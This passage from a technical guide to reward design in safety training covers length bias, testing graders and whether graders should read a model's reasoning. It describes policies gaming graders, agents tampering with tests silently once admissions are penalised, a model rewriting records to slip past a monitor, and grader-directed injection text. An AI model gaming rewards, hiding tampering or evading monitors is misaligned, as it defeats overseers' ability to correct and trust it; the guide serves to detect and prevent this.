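Safety training can have the same bias. The GRPO formula in Chen and colleagues' safety paper still divides by length. Suppose a 20-token bare refusal and a 400-token refusal with a safe alternative both get an advantage of +1. The bare refusal gets 0.05 per token and the longer one gets 0.0025, so the formula could favour curt refusals even when the grader scores both equally. This is a calculation rather than a measured effect, since Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the correction only on mathematics.

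### Subtracting a penalty or rescaling the reward

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for chat with plain GRPO and with their own method, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling). The table shows scores on two tests of chat quality and, in brackets, the mean response length in tokens.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
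|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

On the larger model, GRPO doubled the length of the Arena-Hard-Auto answers, while GR3 left it almost unchanged and scored higher. After GRPO, the smaller model scored 19 points higher on Arena-Hard-Auto but lower on AlpacaEval. Only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for much of the smaller model's apparent progress.

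The GRPO formula in the paper doesn't divide by length. If the software follows the formula, the extra length came from the reward model, which was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. It was also one of the newer ones, so a policy may still gain by writing more even when the training data is careful.

GR3 changes the reward in four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each a reward between 0 and 1. For chat, the software subtracts the reward model's score for a reference answer and squeezes the difference into that range.
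2. The software divides each answer's length by the group's mean length. An answer of average length gets a ratio of 1, and one twice as long gets 2.
3. It reduces the reward according to that ratio: rescaled reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × length ratio)
4. It computes the advantages from the rescaled rewards as usual.

Because the ratio uses the group's own mean, a hard question that needs long answers doesn't incur a bigger charge than an easy one.

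The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The four invented answers below have a mean length of 200 tokens. The penalty is 0.2 times the length ratio, and α is 0.33.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | After the penalty | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 300 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Good, short | 100 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Bad, long | 300 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Bad, short | 100 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

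The two methods treat good answers almost alike. But with the penalty, shortening a bad answer can raise its score. Rescaling prevents this because a score of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. When Li and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths, the policy's answers quickly got shorter and the task reward fell every time.

The difference has worse consequences for safety. Suppose all four answers to a harmful prompt are unsafe and score 0, but two are 100 tokens long and two are 300. Even a tiny length penalty gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. Training then makes short unsafe answers more likely. Rescaling leaves all four rewards at 0, so the policy learns nothing from these answers.

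Rescaling has a similar weakness. When every answer is a safe refusal that scores 1, the shortest gets the highest reward. Li and colleagues avoid this by dropping groups in which every answer gets the maximum score. Like Wang and colleagues' format factor, rescaling also raises negative scores, so an unsafe answer that scores −1 gets a higher reward if it is longer. A team whose reward includes negative scores has to shift the scale first so that no score is negative.

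To choose α, the team ran a short calibration at the start of training. For each group, they checked whether an imaginary answer with the group's highest reward and average length would have a rescaled reward at least equal to the group's mean. They took the largest α that passed in about 99.9% of groups, which was 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat. With the chat value, an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. A penalty this small probably matters mainly when the other differences in reward within a group are small.

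The method also did well on mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 and 11,079 tokens for plain GRPO. But none of the tests measured safety, and Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for reasoning that becomes too short in safety-critical uses.

### Effects on safety

A length penalty can make a model overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with this reward:

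total reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each run with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. With λ at 0, neither confidence nor accuracy on these questions changed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a team that tested only with those would have missed the drop on open-ended ones.

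They conclude that once length no longer raised the reward, training pushed the model toward another feature that the reward model scored highly. Fein and colleagues' results make this plausible, because all five of their reward models, including the one used here, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

Researchers have also measured what happens to safety when a model reasons for less time. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared several ways to shorten reasoning. These are some of their results on the harmful prompts in HarmBench:

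| Starting model | Method | Mean reasoning tokens | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 682 | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, reinforcement learning towards a requested length | 553 | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | The instruction "Be concise." | 880 | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip, which removes tokens | 500 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | None | 1,378 | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Averaging weights with another model | 224 | 75.2% |
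| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Training on pairs where the better answer is shorter | 376 | 82.2% |

L1 lowered safety by ten points, but shorter reasoning can't be the whole cause. TokenSkip shortened the reasoning more and lowered safety by only 3.5 points, and on the second model, averaging shortened the reasoning by 84% while safety rose. The instruction to be concise made the reasoning on these prompts longer, and safety still fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that shortening the reasoning may overwrite earlier safety training or leave the model less room to consider harm, but they didn't test either explanation.

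L1's training data may matter more. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* that it contained only science and mathematics. They trained two L1 models further on safety prompts, with a reward that combined a guard model's verdict and a length penalty. When they asked the models to reason for between 512 and 3,600 tokens on jailbreak prompts, safety improved as the reasoning got longer. This is more direct evidence, because the same model produced the short and the long reasoning. But the test had only 60 prompts, and the guard model that supplied the reward also judged the results.

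Two other effects follow from the arithmetic, but no experiment seems to have measured them directly. First, a length bonus can reward warnings. Suppose the company adds 0.1 to the reward per 100 tokens to encourage thorough explanations. A correct answer about the frozen Python process then earns 0.2 more with 200 tokens of warnings about unsaved work. Warnings placed before full instructions for a crime earn the same bonus.

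The second is that a length penalty can favor curt refusals. In the bank-account example, the refusal with a safe alternative scored 0.6 for helpfulness and the bare refusal scored 0.1. If the first has 215 tokens and the second has 15, a penalty above 0.0025 per token (0.5 ÷ 200) gives the bare refusal the higher reward. If the grader scores only safety, the two refusals tie, and any length penalty favors the bare one.

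### Three checks before training

The simplest check is to pad a fixed answer and score it again. The *repeat_pad* test in *BabelJudge* (2026) adds repeated sentences to the end, which makes the answer strictly worse. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives instructions for a subtler version, in which a language model adds relevant but redundant phrases without changing the facts. A safety team should also pad with apologies and warnings, and should test refusals and unsafe answers as well as helpful ones. The padded version should never score higher than the original unless the behaviour policy requires the added text. It's also worth deleting essential content from some answers, because a grader that favours short text would pass the padding check.

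Another check uses pairs of natural answers to the same prompt. People mark the better answer in each pair, and the team measures how often the grader agrees with them, first on pairs whose lengths are within, say, 10% of each other, and then on pairs in which the better answer is much shorter. If agreement is 85% on the first group and 60% on the second, length is probably swaying the grader. Random pairs contain too few of the second kind, so the team may have to search for them. *BiasReducer* (2026) searched a public collection of human preferences and built a set of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

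The last check is a regression, which estimates how much the grader's score changes with length. A plain correlation isn't enough. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length isn't the dominant factor. But that figure can't separate a grader that likes length from one that likes good answers which happen to be long. The team should therefore have people label the quality of each answer and compare lengths only among answers with the same label:

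score = starting value for the quality label + slope × length

Suppose the company grades six answers to harmless questions:

| Human label | Tokens | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 0.30 |
| Poor | 200 | 0.34 |
| Poor | 300 | 0.38 |
| Good | 200 | 0.64 |
| Good | 300 | 0.68 |
| Good | 400 | 0.72 |

In a regression that ignores the labels, the score rises by about 0.12 per 100 tokens. Among answers with the same label, it rises by only 0.04, so two thirds of the apparent preference for length comes from the good answers being longer.

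At the same length, a good answer scores 0.30 more than a poor one. Even with the remaining 0.04, 750 tokens of padding would raise a poor answer's score to that of a good one, and many runs allow responses far longer than 750 tokens. Much smaller differences in length could matter in a group of answers of similar quality, since little else would separate their scores.

A real check needs hundreds of answers, and separate regressions for harmful and harmless prompts. The safest answers to harmful prompts are often short refusals, which can hide a preference for length elsewhere if the prompts are pooled. Coarse labels can also produce a slope, because the longer answers marked "good" may be better than the shorter ones. If the regression shows a slope but the padding check shows no effect, the labels are probably too coarse.

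### When to add a length term

If the checks show that the grader rewards padding, the team should try to fix the grader first. If the grader is a language model, clearer instructions may be enough. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias in a reward model by removing the direction in its activations that separates padded from concise answers, without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard test. Dividing the loss by each rollout's length also creates a length bias, which a fixed divisor removes without changing the reward.

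A length term makes sense if the grader still gives padded answers higher scores after that, or if length matters in its own right. For example, a voice assistant may have to keep its answers short, and long reasoning costs money. The term shouldn't replace judgements about safety or helpfulness, which vary too much with the prompt.

The safest form charges nothing for ordinary lengths and has a fixed maximum. Li and colleagues describe one from a method called DAPO, in which the penalty starts near a length limit, grows steadily and then stops growing. If the company's answers rarely need more than 600 tokens, it could use:

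penalty = 0 up to 600 tokens, then rising evenly to 0.1 at 800 tokens, and 0.1 beyond that

The maximum should be smaller than the smallest quality difference the company cares about. Here the maximum is 0.1 and the two refusals differ by 0.5, so it can't reverse their order, and neither refusal is long enough to incur it anyway.

Limiting the length term to a small maximum doesn't help when all the other scores in a group are equal, so the company should leave the term out of those groups. It should also apply the term only to answers that pass the safety threshold, and measure the answer's length separately from the reasoning's, so that the policy doesn't get a higher reward by reasoning less about a harmful request.

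Before training with the new reward, the company can have the starting model write 16 answers to each prompt and pick the highest-scoring one, scoring first without the length term and then with it. If the answers picked with the term include more bare refusals, more confident wording or more errors, the term is changing more than length. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing this way with at least two models, because they prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to tell which had happened.

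## Testing the graders before training

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the grader scores well by mistake. A grader that agrees with people 95% of the time before training can therefore be wrong more often during it. The length checks test for one such mistake. A team also needs to know how often its grader is wrong about safety, in which direction, and whether the policy could learn to cause those errors.

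### What the grader's errors teach

Suppose the company's policy generates 1,000 rollouts, of which 20 are unsafe. The grader misses 10% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A flagged rollout scores 0 and every other rollout scores 1.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The grader is right about 949 of the 1,000 rollouts (94.9%). But only 18 of its 67 flags are correct (27%), and it misses two unsafe rollouts, which receive the full reward. A grader that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time but would miss every unsafe rollout.

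The harm from grading errors depends on their pattern. If the errors are random, a safe rollout earns 0.95 on average and an unsafe one earns 0.10, so training still favors safe rollouts, but with more noise. Suppose instead that both missed rollouts open with a warning, and that the grader always misses unsafe answers of that kind, so they always earn 1. When all eight rollouts for a harmful prompt are unsafe and the grader misses one, GRPO gives the missed rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If training raises the missed kind from 2 rollouts per 1,000 to 200, and the grader still catches the other 18 unsafe rollouts, its miss rate rises from 10% to 92% even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

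False flags push the policy away from good answers. If the grader wrongly flags one answer in a group of eight safe ones, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If the grader tends to wrongly flag frank answers about medicines, the policy learns to answer vaguely or refuse. False flags in the example outnumber correct ones by almost three to one, so a team that tracks only missed harm could train an over-cautious model without finding the cause. The team should measure both error rates separately for harmful, boundary and ordinary prompts.

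### Building a gold set

To measure those rates, the team needs responses whose correct labels it knows. For their gold set, Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand: 268 to prompts that the model should answer, 132 to prompts that call for a hard refusal and 118 to prompts that call for a soft one. They had a language model generate the responses so that the set would cover every content area and every fault. They labelled each response by answering the grader's own yes-or-no questions, one per property. They had noticed that language models are more accurate at answering specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a response against a whole policy. Separate labels also show where a grader fails. With one overall label, a team can't tell whether the grader overlooks insults or disallowed content.

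The team tested graders of four sizes:

| Grader | Approximate training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. Even a grader with 93.6% accuracy on individual questions can be less accurate on whole responses, because the verdict on a response can depend on several answers. If five questions decide whether a refusal is ideal, and the errors are independent, the grader gets all five right only 72% of the time (0.936⁵). Real errors probably cluster on the same difficult responses, which would make the true figure higher.

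Mu and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions by hand until they worked well on these same 518 responses, so its accuracy on new responses is probably below 93.6%. It is better to split the gold set, rewrite the instructions using one part, and measure accuracy once on the other.

They then trained a medium-sized policy with graders of different sizes. The policy's safety hardly depended on the grader's size, but over-refusal fell as the grader grew. With small graders, the reward mostly encouraged refusing, and the policy learned to refuse well. Somewhat larger graders reduced refusals but didn't teach good style. Only the largest graders reduced refusals and taught good style. A team that checked the trained model only for disallowed content would have seen little difference between a weak grader and a strong one.

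The team chose a grader trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

A random sample of rollouts makes a poor gold set because it contains too few unsafe ones. If the company labels the 1,000 rollouts above and finds that the grader missed 2 of the 20 unsafe ones, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. With 20 misses among 200 unsafe responses, the range narrows to between 6% and 15%. Even if the grader misses none of 100, the true rate could still be about 3%. So the company should deliberately collect unsafe responses, either from a model without safety training or from its own attacks on the starting model, and then apply the measured error rates to the mix of safe and unsafe responses that the policy produces.

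The company might settle on 600 responses: 200 unsafe answers, 200 good refusals, and 200 responses to boundary prompts, half of which are needless refusals. Two people label each response without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's, and a third person settles disagreements. If two careful people disagree about one response in ten, the behaviour policy is probably unclear about those responses, and no grader can agree with both people on more than 90% of the set. The company should fix the wording of the policy before concluding that the grader is at fault.

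### Stress tests

A gold set tests the grader only on responses that someone thought to include. A stress test takes a response with a known label, changes one thing about it, and checks whether the score moves as it should.

| Change | Correct result | What the policy learns if the grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the response | Same score | To use whichever wording scores best |
| Add a disclaimer to an unsafe answer | Still unsafe | To warn and then comply |
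| Give every prompt the same stock refusal | Low score on harmless prompts | To refuse everything |
| Add text addressed to the grader | No higher score | To write for the grader instead of the user |

The test compares each response with an altered copy of itself. Suppose the grader misses 20 of the 200 unsafe answers, but misses 70 when the same answers open with "For educational purposes only". The added phrase raises the miss rate from 10% to 35%, but accuracy on the original gold set does not change.

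Paraphrases need to be checked by hand, because rewording can drop the one detail that made an answer dangerous. They also show how noisy the grader is. If five versions of one refusal score between 0.80 and 0.90, differences of that size are noise, and GRPO can magnify them.

The test should pair the stock refusal with self-harm prompts as well as harmless ones, because a grader that scores it highly on the self-harm prompts does not distinguish hard refusals from soft ones.

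Text addressed to the grader can raise a response's score because the grader is a language model that reads the response in the same context window as its own instructions, and it can mistake text in the response for instructions. To test for this, the company could append to a response a claim that an expert has approved the answer, a made-up score, or a false end to the response followed by new instructions. If any of these raises the score, the company should mark off the response more clearly, tell the grader to treat everything inside as material to judge, and run the test again.

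One altered copy per response is a weak test of a grader, because the policy will try far more than one during training. Anthropic measured the effect of repeated attempts in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. It took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to be less noticeable. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every one a severe issue. After up to ten rounds of five versions each, in which the model could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% were rated less than severe. Anthropic calls the repeated test unrealistically harsh for its monitor, because it doesn't train models against the monitor. But a policy is trained against its reward, and although it can't read the grader's reasoning, it gets a score for each of thousands of attempts. A company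 testing its graders should therefore also have a model rewrite unsafe answers over many rounds, keeping whichever version scores highest.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can find faults that nobody thought to write a stress test for. The starting model writes n responses to each prompt, the company scores them all with the complete reward, and people read the highest-scoring one. With 500 prompts and n = 64, the software grades 32,000 responses and people read 500. They should also read 500 randomly chosen responses to the same prompts, with the two sets shuffled together and unlabeled.

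If the average reward rises from 0.70 for the random responses to 0.95 for the winners, but people find 80% of the random responses acceptable and only 78% of the winners, the reward is selecting for something other than quality. It also helps to read the winners at n = 4 and n = 16. If quality improves up to n = 16 and then drops at larger n, that suggests the reward works only under light optimization pressure.

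A formula gives the amount of pressure, as a divergence from the starting model in the same units as the KL penalty. Let u be a response's rank among everything the model might write for the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. In ordinary sampling, every value of u is equally likely. For a response at rank u to win, the other n − 1 must all rank below it, so winning responses have that rank n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as often as ordinary ones. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives:

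divergence = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

For n = 64, that is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. The formula assumes no two responses tie. When the grader gives many responses the same score, the winner is chosen partly at random and the divergence is smaller.

Failing this test is a good reason to change the reward, but passing it is evidence only about small divergences from the starting model. Each doubling of n, the number of samples per prompt, adds at most about 0.7 to the divergence, so n = 1,024 reaches only 5.9, and reaching 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples. Bai, Jones and colleagues considered divergences of up to 100 typical in their 2022 runs.

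Sampling also doesn't update the model on the responses that score well. Suppose the starting model uses some trick once in 10,000 responses, and the grader scores it too highly. The trick will appear about three times in 32,000 responses, and three strange winners out of 500 are easy to dismiss. In training, each of those three responses would get a large advantage and make the trick more likely next time, until it was no longer rare.

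### How long a known bias takes to surface

In an ordinary run it is hard to say when this starts, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer or all of the grader's quirks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a quirk of their own. One language model scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Another checked only whether the answer showed one chosen habit, and the policy trained on the combination:

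total reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the habit is present, otherwise 0)

They recorded both parts, so they could see whether the reward rose because the answers improved or because of the habit. The rubric score is "clean" only in that it lacks the added bonus, since the model that produces it has biases too.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and the medical dataset HealthBench, and tried four habits on each. They considered hacking to have begun once the gap between the total reward and the rubric score had passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers that showed the habit had passed another. They calculated the starting step for 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common one.

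| Rewarded habit | VerInstruct: first step of hacking | HealthBench: first step of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | 68 |
| A particular layout | 301 | None seen |
| Praising its own answer | 478 | 460 |

The bonus was available from step 1 in all eight runs, but it took 68 to 478 steps to have this effect in six of them and never had it in the other two. A 400-step pilot run would have missed the self-praise bias on both datasets. Adding one sentence of self-praise to an answer and rescoring it would have exposed the bias before training, but only if someone had thought to test for self-praise.

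Wang and colleagues can partly explain the timing. Over the first 60 steps, they compared how often each habit appeared in good and poor answers. On both datasets, hacking began sooner for habits that were more strongly associated with good answers, presumably because training for quality also made those habits more common until the policy could gain reward from them. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, and the policy began to exploit it last. This pattern comes from six runs of one small model, but it suggests that stress tests should start with features that good answers often have, such as a polite tone or a short caveat, since a bias towards them would surface soonest.

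A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but did not change the order. Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was layout, which the model managed only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

Training with the bonus for self-praise made the model perform worse on both tests. On IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

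They also compared ways to find the step where hacking started from the training logs alone, with the two parts of the reward hidden. The best was an agent that read rollouts from early and late in the run, guessed what had changed, counted how often it occurred, and searched for the step where the count began to rise sharply. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. General coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in all six but located its start less accurately. Two monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six, and showing them the scores didn't help. The problem with an answer that ends with a blessing, for example, is visible only when the answer is compared with those from 100 steps earlier. Since every run contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure the rate of false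 alarms.

### What the grader may read

A grader needs to see the user's prompt, since the right response depends on it. To grade an agent, it needs to see the commands the agent ran and their results. It is harder to decide whether the grader should also see the policy's reasoning.

There are decent arguments for grading the reasoning. A model that refuses for the wrong reason may fail on the next prompt, which is why *AUDITPLAN* ties its reward to the plan that comes before the answer. SEAR can't work without a score for the reasoning. If users can see the reasoning, it may reveal the instructions that the answer withholds. And a policy that games its task sometimes says so in its reasoning, which a grader that sees only the output would miss.

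Lowering the reward when an agent admits in its reasoning that it will cheat creates a problem. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and four rollouts all pass the tests. Two repaired the program honestly and two tampered with the tests, but only one of the two that tampered wrote in its reasoning that it would.

| Rollout | Score if the grader reads reasoning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 1 | +0.58 |
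| Honest repair | 1 | +0.58 |
| Tampers and writes so | 0 | −1.73 |
| Tampers and doesn't write so | 1 | +0.58 |

Training now makes silent tampering more likely and the admission less likely. Total tampering may fall for a while, but what remains is harder to find. If the grader had read only the output, all four would have scored 1, and this group would have given the policy no training signal. Tampering would have continued, but anyone who read the reasoning could still have seen it, and the designers could have protected the tests.

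This loss matters only if the reasoning is informative to begin with. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It relies on the weaker claim that when a task takes many dependent steps, a model that leaves them out of its written reasoning loses most of the benefit of writing. Complicated plans should therefore leave traces in the reasoning, even if simple motives don't, but scoring the reasoning could remove those traces.

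In most safety runs, the training grader should read the prompt, the answer and the actions, but not the reasoning. A separate monitor should read the reasoning and report problems to people, who then fix the faulty task or reward. A team that does score the reasoning should say so and stop treating clean reasoning as evidence of safety.

Keeping reasoning away from the grader takes some engineering. In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved graphical computer interfaces, office work and a few scientific and technical environments. The error had also affected two earlier models. Anthropic didn't know how much it had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's revised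 estimates from August, which were 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for its successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two checks that take little effort. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The first is to read 100 random examples of the exact text that reaches the grader. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that all 100 look clean is about 0.02%, but a fault in one episode out of 10,000 would be missed 99% of the time. The second is to change only the reasoning in a rollout, score it again, and look for any change in score larger than the grader's usual noise. This check is better at catching rare faults because software can run it at scale.

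Hiding the reasoning may not protect it completely. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning sharply from output and sometimes think in the output, so pressure on one carries over to the other. Redwood considers this a bigger influence than the accidents.

### A different grader for the final evaluation

If the same grader supplies the reward and scores the final test, any of its errors that the policy learned to exploit will count as improvements, even on new prompts. In addition to a blind test with human judges, Mu and colleagues ran three automatic graders on responses to the 790 unsafe WildChat prompts. The table shows the share of responses that each grader rated safe.

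| Training | Their own rules, as in the reward | Their moderation model | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

Rule-based rewards improve on helpfulness training by 27 points when graded by the team's own rules, but by less than 10 when graded by Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta. The graders disagree almost entirely about the helpfulness-only model. For the policy trained against the rules, the scores from the rules, Llama Guard 2 and a moderation model are within a point of each other. If that policy had learned to exploit the rules, the other two graders should have scored it lower. The moderation model is only partly independent, since the team had also used it to select prompts and filter example answers.

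Checking the results with a different model isn't enough if that model shares the grader's weakness. Wang and colleagues' self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, while the model they trained without the bonus scored 8.5. On IFBench, where a program can verify whether a model followed the instructions, the self-praising model scored almost ten points lower than the other. The team suspects that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favor self-praise.

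So the company should choose an evaluation grader from another developer, write its instructions from scratch using the behaviour policy, and put it through the same stress tests. It should also have people read a few hundred answers, and use a program for anything a program can check. Like any held-out test, the evaluation grader must not be used for tuning. Anthropic applies this rule to its monitoring and audits. When one of them reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple separate test that reproduces it, compares remedies on that test, and draws the training data from a third source.

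## Deciding whether the run is ready to start

Even with a sound reward and accurate graders, a run may teach the policy nothing, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes. GRPO also needs a mix of good and bad answers to the same prompt. A team can check both conditions in an afternoon by sampling from the starting model.

### The chance of a mixed group

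Suppose the policy answers a certain harmful prompt safely with probability p, and the software samples G independent rollouts. All of them are safe with probability pᴳ, and all are unsafe with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. In every other case the group is mixed:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the policy learns only from mixed groups.

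| Chance of a safe rollout (p) | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 48% |

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the last row, because they use more rollouts. With p at 0.02, one group of 32 has a 48% chance of being mixed, but the same 32 rollouts split into four groups of eight produce 0.6 mixed groups on average. The larger group does give a lone safe answer a bigger advantage (+5.6 instead of +2.6), so the policy learns more from it, but the 32 rollouts are equally likely to include a safe answer either way.

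The chance of a safe answer, p, differs between prompts, so putting its average into the formula overstates the share of mixed groups. If the policy always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the other half, p averages 0.5 but no group is mixed. The team should count mixed groups directly, and do the same for boundary prompts, where the good outcome is a proper answer.

If the grader gives partial scores, rewards can vary within a group even when every answer in it is unsafe. The team should therefore count groups with at least one acceptable answer separately from groups whose scores merely differ.

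### What happens when every answer is unsafe

Chen and colleagues derived this formula to explain their trial run, in which half of the groups had eight unsafe rollouts out of eight. If every prompt had been equally hard, that share would correspond to a p of about 8%.

Their unsafe answers to difficult prompts also grew more varied, which they attribute to an entropy bonus. This is a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers. When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the entropy bonus and the KL penalty still act on the policy. If the policy can't reach any safe answer, these two terms push it towards:

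new probability of an answer ∝ (its probability under the reference model)^α

α = KL weight ÷ (KL weight + entropy weight)

Both weights were set to 1, so α is one half. An unsafe answer that was 16 times as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Without the bonus, α is 1 and this drift disappears. A weight of 1 is large for an entropy bonus, so the effect may be weaker in other runs. A team should still check whether its software turns the bonus on by default.

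All-unsafe groups might also explain why Qwen3-4B gave more harmful responses on StrongREJECT after plain GRPO, but the analysis doesn't establish this. In the same run, harmful responses fell from 38.2% to 32.6% on HarmBench and from 43.0% to 34.5% on WildJailbreak.

### Giving the policy something to learn from

Two parts of Beacon, Chen and colleagues' full method, deal with weak learning signals. The first filters rollouts. It pairs the rollout with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then drops the pair with the smallest gap, leaving six of the eight rollouts. This concentrates training on the clearest contrasts, but it can't help when all the rollouts in a group have the same advantage.

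The second part adds a reference answer, a known safe response to each harmful prompt. Alongside GRPO, the model is trained to reproduce that response token by token, so it still gets a training signal even if all eight of its own attempts fail.

The table gives the average error on Qwen3-8B over three tests of harmful responses and one of over-refusal.

| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.5% |
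| Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 12.5% |
| Three GRPO variants with other fixes for weak signals | 16.1% to 16.5% |
| Beacon | 1.9% |

One of the three variants was GDPO, which normalises each reward component separately. This rescales the rewards but doesn't add a safe answer to a group that lacks one.

Beacon's result was similar with other graders, at 2.1% with GPT-6 and 1.9% with human annotators. Four automated attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, compared with about 11.8% after plain GRPO. On the distilled 7B model, however, 30.9% of HarmBench responses were still harmful, only slightly below plain GRPO's 31.9%.

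The study gives better evidence for the whole method than for any one part of it. Adding reference answers to filtering raised the share of safe rollouts from 24.3% to 49.7%, but the full method without reference answers reached 50.4%. One row of the same comparison also lists an average error of 2.36% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%. These can't both be right if the average covers the same four tests as the main results, because over-refusal alone would add 3.6 points to the average.

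*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put the supervised training after reinforcement learning. Answering a harmful request earned 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on the refusal's quality. The training set had about 800 harmful requests that the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already refused and about 800 disguised versions that it answered, so most GRPO groups contained only refusals or only answers. GRPO still raised the refusal rate on the disguised requests from 0% to 48%. Either the model occasionally refused them when sampled, or training on the undisguised requests carried over to them.

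To make these refusals reliable, the team sampled many answers to each disguised request from the half-trained policy and kept the best refusal. If none of the answers was a refusal, another model wrote one. They then fine-tuned the policy on these refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The average StrongREJECT score, which reflects how specific and convincing the harmful answers are, fell by 43.2% on five kinds of attack that they had not used in training.

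The finished model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts, mostly those involving fiction or roleplay. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. The reinforcement-learning stage used no harmless prompts, which may account for part of this loss.

For most teams, the simplest remedy is a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It raises p directly, and the team can measure the change before starting the main run. Dropping the hard prompts would also raise the share of mixed groups, but it would leave the model's worst failures uncorrected.

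### Pilot and control runs

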